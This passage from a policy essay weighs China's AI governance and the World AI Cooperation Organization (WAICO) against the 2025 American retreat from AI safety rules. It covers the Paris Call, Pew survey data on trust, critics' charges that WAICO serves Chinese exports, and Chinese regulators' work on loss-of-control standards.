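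China was also missing from a more safety-minded agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, the day Guo spoke about WAICO's 38 members. The Next Web, in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), reported that signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They included France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic. China's absence weakens the idea that it was filling a gap the United States had left, because the agreement was an opportunity to do so on safety itself. It doesn't make China look worse than the United States, which also stayed out.

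UN Secretary-General António Guterres was more encouraging. He went to Shanghai in July, called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative, and said that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, thought WAICO could become a leading institution. Both were guests of the organisers, but Guterres's view that every nation needs a seat is consistent with China's argument for the UN and hard to reconcile with American policy. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in 2025 that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI.

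*How People Around the World View AI* (Pew Research Center, 2025) measured public trust in 25 countries that spring. A median of 53% of adults trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. The survey took place soon after Vance's speech and more than a year before WAICO existed, so it doesn't show how opinion has moved since. The sample also leans towards Europe and other rich countries, and only four of the 25 joined WAICO in July 2026. Still, the American retreat had not by itself made China more trusted than the United States.

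### Influence, sales and sincerity

Critics of WAICO say that it serves Chinese influence and exports. The plan to match buyers with suppliers gives them a good argument, because hardly any member besides China has an industry that could supply much. A ministry that trains its staff on Chinese models will probably buy Chinese systems afterwards, and will then have a reason to prefer Chinese technical standards. AI Under Heaven calls the Shanghai conference a "shopfront" for Chinese products and governance ideas. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Kristy Loke treats openness as a strategic narrative.

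Some American critics go further. *Red Lines* (2026), from an American think tank, calls advanced Chinese AI "a serious and growing threat" to national security and counts at least seven Chinese developers of formidable open-weight systems. Someone who accepts this will see help for the Global South as a way of spreading the threat. China's own new export controls on AI also give critics a new reason to question its consistency, since China complains about technology barriers. Concordia AI, which explained the controls in late October, did not expect them to end open-weight releases.

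A selfish motive does not make a promise empty. Lan Xue had openly said that Chinese companies would gain business from helping other countries. But a civil servant in Lesotho who learns to use AI in a hospital benefits whatever Beijing hoped to gain from the course. Washington's programme for exporting American AI also mixes help with self-interest. Cai and Wang had similarly argued that Biden's rivalry with China gave him a reason to prevent an AI disaster at home. By the same reasoning, the Chinese government has more to lose from an AI disaster in China because it advertises itself as responsible.

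This reply works better for China's promise of access than for its promise of caution. Foreign governments can count Xi's 5,000 training places, so China's concern for its reputation gives it a reason to deliver them. They can't easily see whether a Chinese laboratory tested an unreleased model for its ability to help make biological weapons, so the same concern gives China much less reason to require that test. China's record so far is also stronger on access than on caution.

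WAICO will produce better evidence once it is working. If members can choose American or European suppliers through it, the charge that it is a sales channel will be harder to defend. Publishing an unflattering test of a Chinese model, as CAICT has done in China, would be even more persuasive.

### Whether the American turn made speed respectable

The American shift may have affected Chinese policy as well as Chinese opinion. In 2023, a Chinese official who argued for strict rules could point out that the United States was writing them too. From 2025, an opponent could answer that the United States had stopped, and that rules would only slow China down. If this happened often, the American shift made China less careful while giving it a chance to appear more careful.

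China's domestic AI plan of August 2025 said little about safety, and the revised Cybersecurity Law two months later gave developers no new duties. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving in the models it monitors, while safety against loss of control "stagnates". In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold, but these indices can rise because models have become more capable, even if developers are no less careful.

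The timing of China's other rules, however, suggests that American deregulation did not make caution embarrassing in Beijing. If it had, regulators would probably have done less after Vance's speech. Both later editions of the TC260 framework came out after the speech, and each covered loss of control more fully than the one before. The new working group, the policy on agents and the draft mandatory standard all date from 2026. According to The Straits Times, Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting that August that China was speeding up research into a broader AI law.

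Chinese officials also had their own reasons to favour speed. The Party was saying well before 2025 that failure to develop was the greatest threat to security. No Chinese regulator is known to have cited American deregulation as a reason to weaken a rule, though such an argument would more likely come up in a closed meeting than in a published text.

American chip controls may have done more harm to Chinese safety work than American silence about safety. Graylin and colleagues write that China is short of leading chips for safety evaluation as well as for training and running models. A company with too few chips has to choose between testing the model it has and training the next one. The controls began years before Trump stopped talking about safety, so the 2025 shift did not cause this harm.

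China might have gone further if the United States had kept its own rules. If American developers had still been required in 2026 to report their tests for biological and chemical misuse, Chinese scientists could have asked for the same requirement without seeming to handicap their own industry. The mandatory standard on agents will give some indication of how much American rules matter, because its drafters have none to match. If they keep the standard strict after companies complain about the cost, they will show that Chinese regulators can restrain the industry without an American example.
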